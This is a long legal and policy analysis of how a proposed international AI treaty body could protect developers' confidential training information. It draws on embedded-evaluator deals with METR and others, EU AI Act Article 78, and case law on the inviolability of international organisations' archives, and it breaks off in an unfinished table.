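Anthropic gave up the veto in October 2026, when it announced employee-like access for a METR team, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, and gave computing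 and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. Developers would be asked for the same information under an international agreement.

The redaction right proved important within weeks, when METR examined in November how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published account, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could still disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. The paper included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

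METR also remained free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public could read METR's judgement but could not see most of the best evidence for it.

OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Evaluators have pressed for deeper access because tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued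 that such tests could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. If that is right, useful oversight will keep moving towards the stage where developers have the most confidential information to protect.

These arrangements are new, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is a serious weakness in oversight, but a firm worried about its secrets would probably value the power to revoke access more than any other term.

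### Which terms a treaty body could adopt

| Current term | Use in a treaty |
|---|---|
| Evaluators work at the developer's offices on its equipment | Yes, for code and data that inspectors can review on site |
| Developer redacts reports before publication | Yes for public reports, but hard to extend to reports for member states |
| Evaluator discloses that redactions occurred and whether they affected its findings | Yes |
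| Developer can ask for a delay in publication | Yes for public reports, with a fixed limit |
| Developer chooses the evaluator and can end its access | No, because the developer could then escape inspection |

Redaction would fail between rival governments because they want the evidence as well as the conclusion. If an American company removed most of the important evidence from a report on its own training, China would have little reason to believe the rest, and the United States would react the same way to a redacted Chinese report. A treaty could instead let the secretariat see everything and send member states only its findings, much as METR does with the public. This would protect a developer far better than unfiltered sharing, but both governments would have to trust the secretariat's judgement, and Scher and colleagues assume they will not.

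Delay is easier to adapt because training secrets lose value quickly. Holding back the technical details of a public report for a year could protect much of what a competitor would want. But a secretariat could not wait that long to tell member states about a suspected violation, so the delay would have to apply only to publication.

The right to end a contract has no close equivalent in a treaty. A company that suspects an evaluator of leaking can immediately stop supplying information and sue in an ordinary court, although a nonprofit evaluator could hardly pay for the loss of a frontier training method. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only a state can withdraw. It must give 12 months' notice and either remove its large chip clusters from its territory or make them permanently inoperable, which a government is unlikely to do over one company's stolen code.

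A narrower right to suspend submissions could restore some of this leverage. After a confirmed leak, a government might stop sending technical files but continue to declare training runs and admit inspectors. The agreement would need an independent person to confirm the leak, since a government could otherwise make a false claim of a leak to hide a prohibited run.

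## The EU AI Act's confidentiality article as a template

Officials who receive documents from frontier developers in Europe already work under a binding confidentiality clause. The EU AI Act's *Article 78* covers whatever authorities obtain while they apply the Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. A treaty drafter could copy some of its wording almost unchanged. Other parts would lose much of their effect elsewhere, because they rely on EU laws and EU courts.

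Article 78's confidentiality duty began to apply on 2 August 2025. The EU AI Act's *Article 113*, which sets the timetable, lists Article 78 among the provisions that apply from that date, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* gives the same date. Developers had to start keeping documentation for regulators on that day, so the duty to protect it started too. One popular online copy of Article 78 incorrectly gives 2 August 2026, when most of the Act began to apply.

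The European Commission's powers to compel developers followed on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a large amendment in July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change Article 78 or its starting date.

### Whom the article binds and what it protects

Paragraph 1 binds the Commission, the national authorities that supervise products on the market, the bodies that certify products, and "any other natural or legal person involved" in applying the Act. The last phrase covers outside experts and probably a cloud company that stores files for the Commission. Under a treaty, each member would have to pass its own law to impose the same duty on such a company.

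The paragraph protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, "including source code". It also protects inspections and audits, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information. The article does not rank these interests, which can conflict, for example when an authority needs to reveal some code to prove a violation. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the purpose is "trustful and constructive cooperation" among authorities, rather than reassuring companies.

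Because the article names source code, a developer does not have to argue that code built from published techniques deserves protection. The article does not name model weights or the choice and mixture of training data. Both would normally qualify as trade secrets, but an AI treaty should list them too.

Authorities must respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", so the standard comes from other laws. For Commission staff, the main one is Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids them to disclose professional secrets, particularly information about companies, even after they leave. National officials follow their own country's secrecy laws, which vary. EU law also includes rules that favour disclosure, such as the regulation on public access to documents, so the phrase also brings in limits on secrecy.

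### The exception from the Trade Secrets Directive

Paragraph 1 protects trade secrets except in the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive. The Directive requires member states to let companies sue people who unlawfully acquire, use or disclose their secrets. Under Article 5, a court must dismiss the claim if the defendant acted for one of these reasons:

- to exercise freedom of expression and information, including freedom of the press;
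- to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, with the aim of protecting the general public interest;
- to tell workers' representatives something they needed for their work;
- to protect a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

In a lawsuit, a judge decides whether the defendant qualifies for the exception. The exception is harder to apply to an official who holds a developer's files, because Article 78 does not state who decides or whether the official must raise the matter internally first. An AI Office engineer who discovered that a developer had hidden a dangerous test result could probably reveal it under the exception for misconduct, but publishing the training code as well would be much harder to justify.

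The last case on the list is the most open-ended, but EU courts can limit it by interpreting it consistently. In a treaty with nearly 200 members, a developer's secrets might lose protection whenever any member's law recognised a competing interest. A drafter would do better to list the permitted disclosures than to copy the cross-reference.

### Limits on requests, storage and sharing

Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The OPCW's rules also limit requests to necessary data but set no general deadline for deletion. A deletion duty is especially useful for checkpoints, because an old copy may still be worth stealing after the authority has no more use for it.

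However, the paragraph sets no date for deletion, and the authority itself decides when it no longer needs the data. The Commission's July 2026 rules for enforcement cases allow it to fine a developer up to five years after an infringement. Steps such as a request for information restart that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. An official could argue that the Commission needs the file for all of that time, and deleting it so late would protect very little.

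Article 78 also does not expressly limit authorities to using information for the purpose for which they collected it. The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment added such a limit, but only for information that the AI Office collects when it supervises AI systems, such as a chatbot built on the developer's own model. The limit does not cover documents about the model itself. A recital in the amendment adds that authorities may use information from AI Act supervision to enforce the EU's law on online platforms, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. It is rare for such consent to rest with the company rather than a government, but a recital guides interpretation and cannot create a duty by itself.

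Paragraph 3 covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with one another or with the Commission. Anyone who wants to disclose it must first consult the authority that supplied it and the organisation that uses the AI system. This rule is most naturally read as applying only where police, border or asylum authorities use certain high-risk systems and disclosure would endanger security. A file about training a frontier model would normally fall outside the rule.

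Even where the rule applies, consultation leaves the decision with whoever holds the information. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for the *Cyber Resilience Act*, a law on the security of digital products, instead required the originating authority's "prior agreement". A drafter who wants to require the originator's consent should start from that wording, but would still need to extend the right from authorities to companies.

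Article 78 also lets police and immigration authorities that develop their own high-risk systems keep the technical documentation on their premises. Only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it or a copy of it. The article does not give AI companies this right, but a treaty could apply the same arrangement to training code.

Paragraph 4 preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, and everyone's duty to provide information under national criminal law. A member state's prosecutor could therefore still obtain the file with a valid demand.

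### Exchange with regulators outside the EU

Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and comply with the relevant international and trade agreements. The two sides must also have concluded a bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangement that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality".

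Article 78 does not define "adequate" or list factors for judging it. EU data protection law uses a similar test for sending personal data abroad, but it lists what the Commission must consider, including the rule of law in the receiving country and its government's access to data. Article 78 also does not require anyone to notify the company or obtain its consent. The wording appears to let a single member state make its own arrangement, so a national authority that had received an American developer's documentation might pass it to a foreign regulator under terms the developer had never seen.

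An international organisation would probably not count as a regulatory authority of a third country. Article 2 of the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), mentions public authorities in third countries and international organisations separately, so lawmakers probably left international organisations out of the confidentiality article deliberately. According to Springlex's *Article 63 Confidentiality*, the final Cyber Resilience Act's slightly wider rule covers "relevant authorities", but they too must belong to third countries.

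The Commission could reply that an international inspectorate exercises its members' regulatory powers jointly, and that "multilateral" allows for this kind of cooperation. But "multilateral" describes the confidentiality arrangement, not the recipient, and courts usually read exceptions to a duty of secrecy narrowly. Even the American and British institutes that test models might not qualify, since they work under voluntary agreements and do not regulate anyone.

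The EU could remove the doubt by adding international organisations to paragraph 5, just as its data protection law already mentions them in its rules on personal data. It could also join the AI agreement. Treaties that the EU concludes bind its institutions and take precedence over ordinary EU legislation, so a treaty duty to report would provide the missing legal basis. If only the member states joined, their authorities would have to reconcile the treaty with Article 78 on their own.

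EU courts could still review the agreement if the EU joined it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can also review a treaty before the EU concludes it. In 2017 it blocked a draft agreement with Canada on airline passenger data because parts of it were incompatible with fundamental rights. Only EU institutions and member states can request this kind of review, so a developer could not.

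### What the AI Office can obtain

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under *Article 53* in the European Commission's online text, developers must document how they train and test these models and give the documentation to the AI Office on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, including the architecture, number of parameters, computation used and training time. Article 53 applies Article 78's confidentiality rules to everything that authorities obtain this way, "including trade secrets".

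The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning they could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk for models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 run used as an example earlier. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission explains that developers must notify it when they know they are developing such a model. This notice resembles the advance declaration in proposals for an AI treaty, but it applies only to models intended for the EU market.

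| Part of the submission | What the AI Office can obtain | When |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Notice of a model above the threshold; total computation and training time | Notice during development; the rest on request |
| Technical file | Documentation of the model and its training; source code | Documentation on request; code for an evaluation |
| Saved copy of the model | Access to the weights | For an evaluation |

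*Article 91* in the European Commission's text lets the Commission request any information it needs to assess compliance, beyond the standard documents. Each request must state a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline. If that information is not enough, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows an evaluation of the model, with access to source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculated in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

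The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators may get access to the model's weights, the computers that run it, and everything the developer's own employees can see. They may also inspect and change the state of the system while testing it. The Commission must specify the technical means and conditions of access. These could allow evaluators to examine the weights on the developer's machines without taking a copy, but there is no guarantee that they will.

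The Commission may also require a developer to switch off logs of what the evaluators do, as far as this protects the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This is reasonable because a developer that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. But without a log, the developer cannot check later whether an evaluator copied something. An AI treaty could have a third party keep the log and open it only if someone alleged a leak.

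Outside experts may carry out evaluations for the Commission. They must follow Article 78 and Article 339. Before appointing them, the Commission must check their security arrangements and consider any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. A developer may object that an expert does not meet the criteria, but it has no veto.

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It has received information from developers since 2025, and most of the relevant developers have signed the code of practice. Besides submitting model reports, signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies Article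 78 to information that signatories submit under its safety chapter. Under the code, some of that information is expected to concern future developments and business plans, which a rival would particularly want.

Signatories commit to keeping the standard documentation up to date and sending it to the AI Office on request, in some cases so that the Office can pass it to national authorities. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have limited each request to the items strictly necessary for the authority's task at the time. This reading of Article 78 suits developers because it would stop an authority from collecting a complete file in case it became useful later.

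### When one developer's secrets become evidence against another

An enforcement case creates a new risk of disclosure. Suppose the Commission wants to fine one developer and has a competitor's documents in its file. The accused developer has a right to see the evidence, but the competitor wants to keep its training methods secret.

The European Commission's procedural rules resolve this by giving different people different versions. The accused developer receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full file, but they may not show it to their client or use it outside the case and related proceedings. If one of them takes a job with the accused developer or a competitor within three years after the investigation ends, they must inform the Commission. The rules place no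 equivalent duty on the Commission's own evaluators after their appointment ends, although they could easily move to a rival laboratory.

If the Commission asks, the competitor must justify its claims of secrecy document by document and supply a version without the secrets. If it does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission may also disclose a genuine secret if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must first tell the competitor, which has one week to object. The Commission can then adopt a reasoned decision, and must wait at least another week before disclosure.

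During that second week, the company can ask the EU's General Court to suspend the decision. The delay comes from *AKZO Chemie v Commission*, a 1986 competition case. The Commission had given a complainant documents that the chemical company AKZO considered secret, and AKZO learned of the decision only afterwards. The Court of Justice annulled the decision and held that the Commission must give a company the chance to go to court before handing over that company's documents.

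### Criticism from both sides

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci (2025) argued that Article 78 protects secrecy too much. In his view, regulators have to prove they strictly need information, while companies can delay them just by asserting that it is secret. He pointed to a 2025 judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the Court of Justice held that a credit-scoring company could not use trade secrecy as a blanket reason to refuse to explain its decisions. He proposed giving companies 30 days to justify a secrecy claim. If they failed, regulators would examine the material in a secure environment.

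For general-purpose models, most of this criticism is misplaced. Article 78 governs what authorities do with information once they have it, and gives companies no right to withhold it. Articles 91 and 92 require developers to supply what the Commission requests. Gauci also quotes Article 78 as providing that protection "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement". Those words do not appear in the article, although it does list effective implementation among the protected interests. A year after he wrote, the Commission's procedural rules introduced deadlines for justifying secrecy in enforcement cases. His objection is stronger where a developer disputes whether a request is strictly necessary, because Article 78 provides no quick way to settle the dispute.

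Companies have the opposite concern. Mondaq's *Trade Secrets in the AI Era* describes how hard it is to meet the EU's disclosure duties without losing the secrecy that gives the information its value. *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), written by the law firm CMS when the rules were still a draft, notes how broad the access powers are.

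The text of Article 78 supports this concern. It does not classify information by sensitivity, so the weights of an unreleased model have the same formal protection as a routine letter. It does not require anyone to tell developers about a breach or about who has read their files. It sets no penalty for officials who leak information, and it leaves compensation to general EU law.

Staffing adds to the risk. Christoph described the unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. He cited the organisation Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A short-staffed office would depend more on outside experts, many of whom have probably worked for AI companies or want to.

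Defenders of the article can answer that the secrecy duty on Commission staff lasts for life, that the standard documentation describes a model without including its code, and that more than 25 companies have signed the code of practice. The signatures are weak evidence of trust, because a developer that does not sign still owes the documentation and, as Christoph noted, can expect more requests for information. Developers also accept these terms to gain access to a large market. A developer that distrusted the AI Office could keep a model out of the EU, but it would have no such option under a treaty covering every large training run.

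### What a treaty could copy

The duty to delete data would work in any treaty, but better with a fixed deadline, such as 90 days after an evaluation ends unless an independent reviewer extends it. A drafter could also copy the security and independence checks for experts, and bar them from working for a competitor for a period after their appointment ends. The rule that only named outside advisers may see a rival's full file needs no special court either, though members would have to punish advisers who broke it.

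The terms "strictly necessary" and "adequate" are harder to transfer to a treaty that has no court. In the EU, a developer can ask the courts to annul a Commission decision that demands too much, and over time the judgments settle what these words mean. Without a court, the secretariat would decide whether its own request was necessary. Member states could disagree for years about whether a country's protection was adequate, and no developer could force an answer. A drafter could reduce the problem by listing the items inspectors may request for each type of check and naming the body that assesses other countries' protection.

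The phrase "in accordance with Union or national law" would be the worst one to copy, because an international organisation has no body of law like the EU's to rely on. The treaty would have to state the standard in its own text, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does in its annex.

The right to object before disclosure is the part of the EU system that is most valuable to a developer and depends most on a court. The Commission waits before disclosing data because a judge can block the disclosure. An AI treaty would need an independent panel that accepted complaints directly from companies and could suspend a transfer within days. Without one, a developer that objected would gain only a week's warning.

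## Inviolability of an international organisation's archives

Inviolability of archives means that national authorities may not search, seize or compel production of an organisation's documents, wherever they are. States grant it because an international organisation has no territory of its own on which to keep its files. A new treaty body would have its offices in one country, whose police and judges could otherwise seize its files or order their production.

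Inviolability overlaps with immunity from legal process, which keeps an organisation and its staff out of national courts. *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025) points out two differences. Immunity only matters once there are legal proceedings, whereas inviolability also rules out a police raid or covert copying. Inviolability also obliges the host state to protect the files as well as leave them alone.

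### Where the protection comes from

The standard wording, in Section 4 of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, makes the UN's archives "and in general all documents belonging to it or held by it" inviolable "wherever located". The words "held by it" matter most to a developer because they cover files the organisation received from others. By 2021, 162 states had ratified the Convention, according to the Lieber Institute's *Hacking International Organizations* (2021), and later treaties usually repeat its provisions word for word.

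Some organisations' founding treaties make their archives inviolable. *Does the Inviolability of Archives Lead to a Catch-22 Situation?* (Kaiser, 2017) gives the example of the World Bank, whose two main lending bodies each have a one-sentence clause to this effect. An organisation normally also signs a headquarters agreement with its host state. This agreement repeats the protections and settles practical matters such as who may enter the building.

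National law also matters, because in some countries a treaty has no effect in court until the legislature acts. The British government makes a separate order for each organisation under the International Organisations Act 1968, typically giving its official archives the same inviolability as those of a foreign embassy. The US International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 also makes archives inviolable, but only for organisations that the United States takes part in and the President has designated by executive order. A later President can limit or withdraw the designation, so an American developer would want a treaty to guarantee inviolability too.

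An AI body's archives would not be inviolable until states granted them that protection. If negotiators made the body part of the United Nations, the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations would cover it from the start. An independent body would need a clause in its own treaty, a headquarters agreement, and new laws or orders in some member states. A developer would have good reason to withhold its technical file until all of these were in force, at least in the host state and the United States.

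The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves most of the OPCW's privileges to later agreements with individual members, but its verification annex protects inspectors' papers and the samples they carry, so those protections don't depend on the later agreements. An AI treaty could protect inspectors' notes and model checkpoints in the same way.

### Stolen papers from the Tin Council

The International Tin Council, a London-based organisation of tin-producing and tin-consuming countries, bought tin to support the price until it ran out of money in 1985. Brokers and banks then litigated the losses in the English courts. In one of these cases, *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd* (No 2), decided by the House of Lords in 1988, private firms in dispute with each other wanted to use the Council's papers as evidence. The Council intervened to stop them, saying that outsiders had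 stolen some of the papers, copied them illicitly, or obtained them by bribing or deceiving its staff.

Sydney Kentridge, counsel for the firms that wanted to use the papers, argued that inviolability protected the Council only against action by the British state. On that view, even a thief could use a stolen document as evidence. Lord Bridge rejected the argument, reasoning that the rule was meant to protect the privacy of communications and that a court that let the violator use the document would be condoning the violation.

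The principle helped the Council very little. As the UK Supreme Court later explained in *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018), the Lords applied it only where the recipient of a document knew that the supplier had no authority to pass it on. They also found that the staff who supplied the disputed papers had that authority. Such authority can be "ostensible", where the organisation let outsiders believe the employee had permission.

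If a publisher suing an AI developer over copyright bought the description of the training data from an analyst it knew had no permission to share it, an English court would refuse to admit the document. But if the analyst's job included discussing submissions with outsiders, the publisher could argue that it reasonably believed the analyst was free to share the description. A secretariat could defeat that argument by publishing the names of the few officials who may release information. Excluding the document from evidence would not stop a rival developer from using a stolen training method, because the rival could do so without going to court.

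A second Tin Council case concerned whether the rule protects facts as well as documents. In *Maclaine Watson & Co Ltd v. International Tin Council (No 2)*, also from 1988, a creditor had won an arbitration award against the Council and sought an order requiring it to disclose its assets. The Council objected that this would violate its archives. The Court of Appeal upheld the order. The Council had no immunity from enforcement of an arbitration award, and it could state what it owned without producing any document from its files.

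An AI body with inviolable archives also needs immunity from giving evidence. A judge who could not demand a developer's technical file might still order the body to state how many chips a run had used, if the body had no immunity from legal process in that kind of case. An analyst called as a witness could be asked the same question.

### The World Bank's files in a Canadian bribery case

The Supreme Court of Canada read the rule much more broadly in *World Bank Group v. Wallace* (2016). The World Bank's anti-corruption unit had heard from informants that executives of an international company were trying to bribe officials in Bangladesh to win a construction contract. It gave Canadian police copies of the informants' emails and its own investigation reports, which the police used to get permission for wiretaps. To challenge the wiretaps, the accused executives asked the trial judge to order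 the Bank to produce more of its files. The investigating officer's own emails had disappeared because of a computer problem, according to Canadian Lawyer's *SCC strikes down subpoena of World Bank employees* (2016).

The trial judge granted the order. According to Kaiser, he reasoned that the Bank could not supply some documents for a prosecution and refuse other relevant ones. The Bank had also sought to benefit from the Canadian proceedings, for example by asking for material the police had seized, so it had to accept their burdens.

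The Supreme Court unanimously set the order aside. It held that "archives" covers current as well as historical records, whether or not anyone has classified them. "Inviolable" means free from any unilateral interference by a state, including searches and orders to produce documents. Handing over some files did not waive protection for the rest. Kaiser argues that if it did, organisations would be well advised not to help the police at all.

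The Bank would have won even without its immunity, because the court also held that Canadian law did not entitle the accused to the files. According to Law Times' *Partial voluntary disclosure of documents did not amount to waiver of immunity*, the accused had to show that the files were reasonably likely to help establish what the officer knew or should have known when he applied for the wiretaps, but they had not done so. The case is therefore a slightly easier test of the Bank's immunity than it looks.

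Kaiser's "catch-22" is that the rule can defeat the prosecutions that organisations want to support. If the accused can argue convincingly that the closed files contain something in their favour, a court may have to acquit them. She nevertheless thinks national courts are not allowed to weigh inviolability against their country's interest in fighting crime, because the protection would be largely ineffective if each of the Bank's 189 members could do so. She expects organisations to use the privilege reasonably. Her argument about the 189 members is hard to answer, although she was not a neutral observer, since she worked at the European Central Bank, which was then in its own dispute over seized papers.

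The ruling has two unwelcome consequences for AI developers. The first affects developers facing charges. If an AI secretariat told American prosecutors about an undeclared training run, the developer could not force the secretariat to produce the rest of its file, even if that file might clear the developer. Gowling WLG's *World Bank immunity upheld by Supreme Court of Canada* (2016) warns companies under investigation by the World Bank of the same problem.

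Inviolability protects the organisation's control over its files but does not guarantee that their contents stay secret. The World Bank voluntarily gave informants' emails to the police. An AI secretariat could likewise give a developer's code to a prosecutor without breaching the rule, and the developer could not invoke the rule to stop it. To prevent this, the treaty would have to forbid the secretariat to release a developer's file, or to waive protection for it, without the developer's consent.

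### When a document stops being part of the archive

The Tin Council also failed to protect papers it had sent to its members. The House of Lords treated the Council as a legal person separate from its member states, so a paper it gave to a member government became that government's paper. This seriously limits the protection an AI agreement could offer, since most of the proposals depend on member states receiving declarations.

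The UK Supreme Court returned to the question in the Bancoult case. Between 1971 and 1973 the British government had removed the Chagos Islanders from their homes, and in 2010 it created a marine reserve around the islands. Olivier Bancoult, who chaired a group of Chagossian refugees, argued that the reserve's real purpose was to stop the islanders from returning. His main evidence was a cable in which the US embassy in London appeared to report a conversation with British officials. WikiLeaks had obtained the cable and two newspapers had published it. The government replied that the cable was part of the embassy's archive and therefore inviolable.

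Lord Mance, writing for himself and three other justices, confirmed that a court in the host country may not normally use documents from a protected archive, or copies of them. This protection applies only if the document is still part of the archive and its contents have not become so widely public that no confidentiality is left. The cable met neither condition, because it had probably leaked from the State Department in Washington or another office that had received it, and newspaper readers around the world had seen it. Bancoult lost his appeal anyway, because the majority concluded that the cable could not have changed the result.

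The condition about publicity adds little to a developer's troubles, because widely published training code would no longer be a trade secret anyway.

Negotiators can do more about the other condition. Lord Mance noted that the London embassy had placed no limit on how the State Department could use or distribute the cable. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, Lord Sumption concluded that a document belongs to a mission's archive while the mission's staff control it. Both opinions suggest that an organisation might keep a shared document in its archive by attaching strict terms. It would be safer to let governments read declarations on the secretariat's system instead of sending them copies. The secretariat would then keep the powers to open, change, delete or transfer the data, which Buchan and Tsagourias, two British-based international lawyers, treat as evidence of control.

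The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, went further in *European Commission v Republic of Slovenia* (2020). In July 2016 Slovenian investigators searched the country's central bank as part of an inquiry into its governor and other staff. They took all the governor's emails and three years of his electronic documents. The European Central Bank (ECB) protested the same day that some of this material belonged to its archives, and later proposed a way to sort it. The prosecutor saw the proposal as interference in his investigation.

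Slovenia relied on the idea behind the Tin Council ruling, that a document sent to a third party is no longer part of the sender's archive. The Court of Justice disagreed. It defined the EU's archives as all documents, in any medium, that EU bodies or their representatives have produced or received in the course of their duties. Zieliński calls this definition very broad in *Inviolability of the archives of the European Central Bank*. National central banks are part of the system that the ECB runs, so they were not third parties, and the ECB documents they held stayed protected.

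An AI body could not count on the same result. The court stressed that EU law has its own concept of archives. When Slovenia warned that a ruling against it might turn every minister's computer into an EU archive, the court stressed that national central banks have unusually close ties to the ECB. If negotiators wanted a US department's copy of a declaration to remain part of the organisation's archive, they would have to state this in the treaty.

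The ECB gained only limited benefit from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-316/19 Commission v Slovenia* (2020), which came more than four years after the seizure. In the meantime, four Slovenian courts had rejected the ECB's claims. The European Commission, which brought the case, could not identify a single protected document because the Slovenian authorities still held them all. The Court of Justice had to infer a breach from the quantity of material seized and the governor's role. It also found that Slovenia had failed to cooperate in undoing the effects of the breach. A ruling four years after a seizure would come far too late to protect an AI developer's training code.

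### Emergencies and national security

Lord Mance left open the possibility that courts could use protected documents in "extraordinary circumstances". He gave two examples, both involving spies. In 1718 the Spanish ambassador to France joined a plot to kidnap the French regent. In 1946, in *Rex v Rose*, a Canadian court used papers that a defector had taken from the Soviet embassy to convict a man of passing secrets to the embassy. It held that a state's fundamental right of self-preservation overrode the embassy's protection. Lord Mance called the decision controversial, and its grounds did not apply to Bancoult's case.

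This old exception could become important for AI. Governments would sign an agreement to limit training partly because they feared catastrophe, and some might invoke self-preservation to see a rival country's training file. It is doubtful that the exception applies to international organisations at all, since an organisation does not conspire on behalf of a foreign power. A treaty could remove the doubt by barring members from overriding inviolability on security grounds, and could give them a quick way to request information from the organisation in an emergency.

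### What the host state owes

The host state must not interfere with the archives and must protect them from others. In 1980, after militants had occupied the US embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice found Iran in continuing breach of its duty to protect the embassy's archives. The militants claimed to have documents from the archives, and Iranian authorities made statements about their contents. The UN considers that host countries must protect organisations from digital as well as physical attacks, but it has not specified how.

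The most detailed answer so far is an agreement between the ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, and Luxembourg, which entered into force in September 2023. States did not create the ICRC by treaty, but more than 110 of them give it similar privileges. Raab-Gray and Marelli, who both work for the ICRC, explained the agreement article by article. These are the parts that an AI body would find most useful:

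- The ICRC's archives include all data, software and equipment that it owns, uses or holds.
- Luxembourg may not interfere with them "by cyber means", or intercept data in transit.
- Officials may not enter the ICRC's part of a data centre without its approval, except in a fire or similar emergency.
- If Luxembourg provides the data centre, it must protect it as well as it protects its own.
- Luxembourg must share certain information it has about cyber operations that harm the ICRC's systems, or could do so.

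The last two promises have limits. The standard of protection depends on how well Luxembourg guards its own data, and a government's ordinary defences might not stop a major power that wanted a frontier model. The duty to share information does not expressly require Luxembourg to stop an attack, and the two sides left the procedure for sharing to a later agreement.

The ICRC had a reason not to ask for more, since a host state that monitors an organisation's network closely enough to defend it can also see what is on it, and heavy reliance on one government would damage the organisation's independence. The problem would be worse for an AI body whose host had a large intelligence service or an AI industry, so a developer might prefer a small host country with neither, even though it would have fewer experts to offer. The secretariat could reduce its dependence on the host by encrypting the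 files and keeping the keys itself.

### Hacking by states

In 2020, news reports revealed that hackers had broken into dozens of UN servers. The UN's computing centre counted 170 per cent more suspicious activity against its partner organisations in 2023 than in 2022. Raab-Gray and Marelli know of no treaty that specifically prohibits hacking an international organisation, apart from those on privileges and immunities.

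Buchan and Tsagourias (2022) conclude in *Hacking international organizations* that member states and host states break international law if they hack an international organisation, because inviolability and related rules cover digital files. In a shorter version for the Lieber Institute, they set out several protections. An organisation's premises include the networks that run on servers in its building. Its property and assets, which arguably include data, are immune from search wherever they are. Its archives are inviolable, provided others can identify them as official records. Its emails resemble a diplomatic bag, so a state may scan them for malicious software but may not read them.

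A state outside the treaty has made no such promise, so Buchan and Tsagourias look to customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. They argue that 162 states have ratified the 1946 Convention, and later treaties have copied it so often, that its main rules now bind all states. They also argue that an organisation with legal personality in international law has these protections against all states, members or not. In support, they cite the Dutch Supreme Court, which held that an international tribunal was immune from its jurisdiction even without an agreement.

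The first argument is plausible but unproven. Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge that a state that ratifies a treaty is normally agreeing to be bound by it rather than expressing a view about unwritten law. The Dutch case concerned a lawsuit, not secret files. States have also spied on international organisations for decades, which makes it harder to infer a prohibition from their conduct. Raab-Gray and Marelli left the question of custom open.

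The second argument would be weakest for the kind of AI body that Scher and colleagues propose. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that the UN had legal personality even against non-members because fifty states, the vast majority at the time, had created it. A coalition that began with the United States and China could not make that claim. If Russia stayed outside and stole a checkpoint from the secretariat, Russian lawyers could argue that their country had never recognised the organisation.

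Even a clear breach gives a claim against the state only to the organisation, not to the developer.

### A submission on the organisation's own servers

Suppose the secretariat stores the American developer's submission for its run of 10^26 operations on servers in its own headquarters, not with a cloud company, and the host state has signed an agreement like Luxembourg's. The protection would then differ from item to item.

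| Item | Would the rule protect it? |
|---|---|
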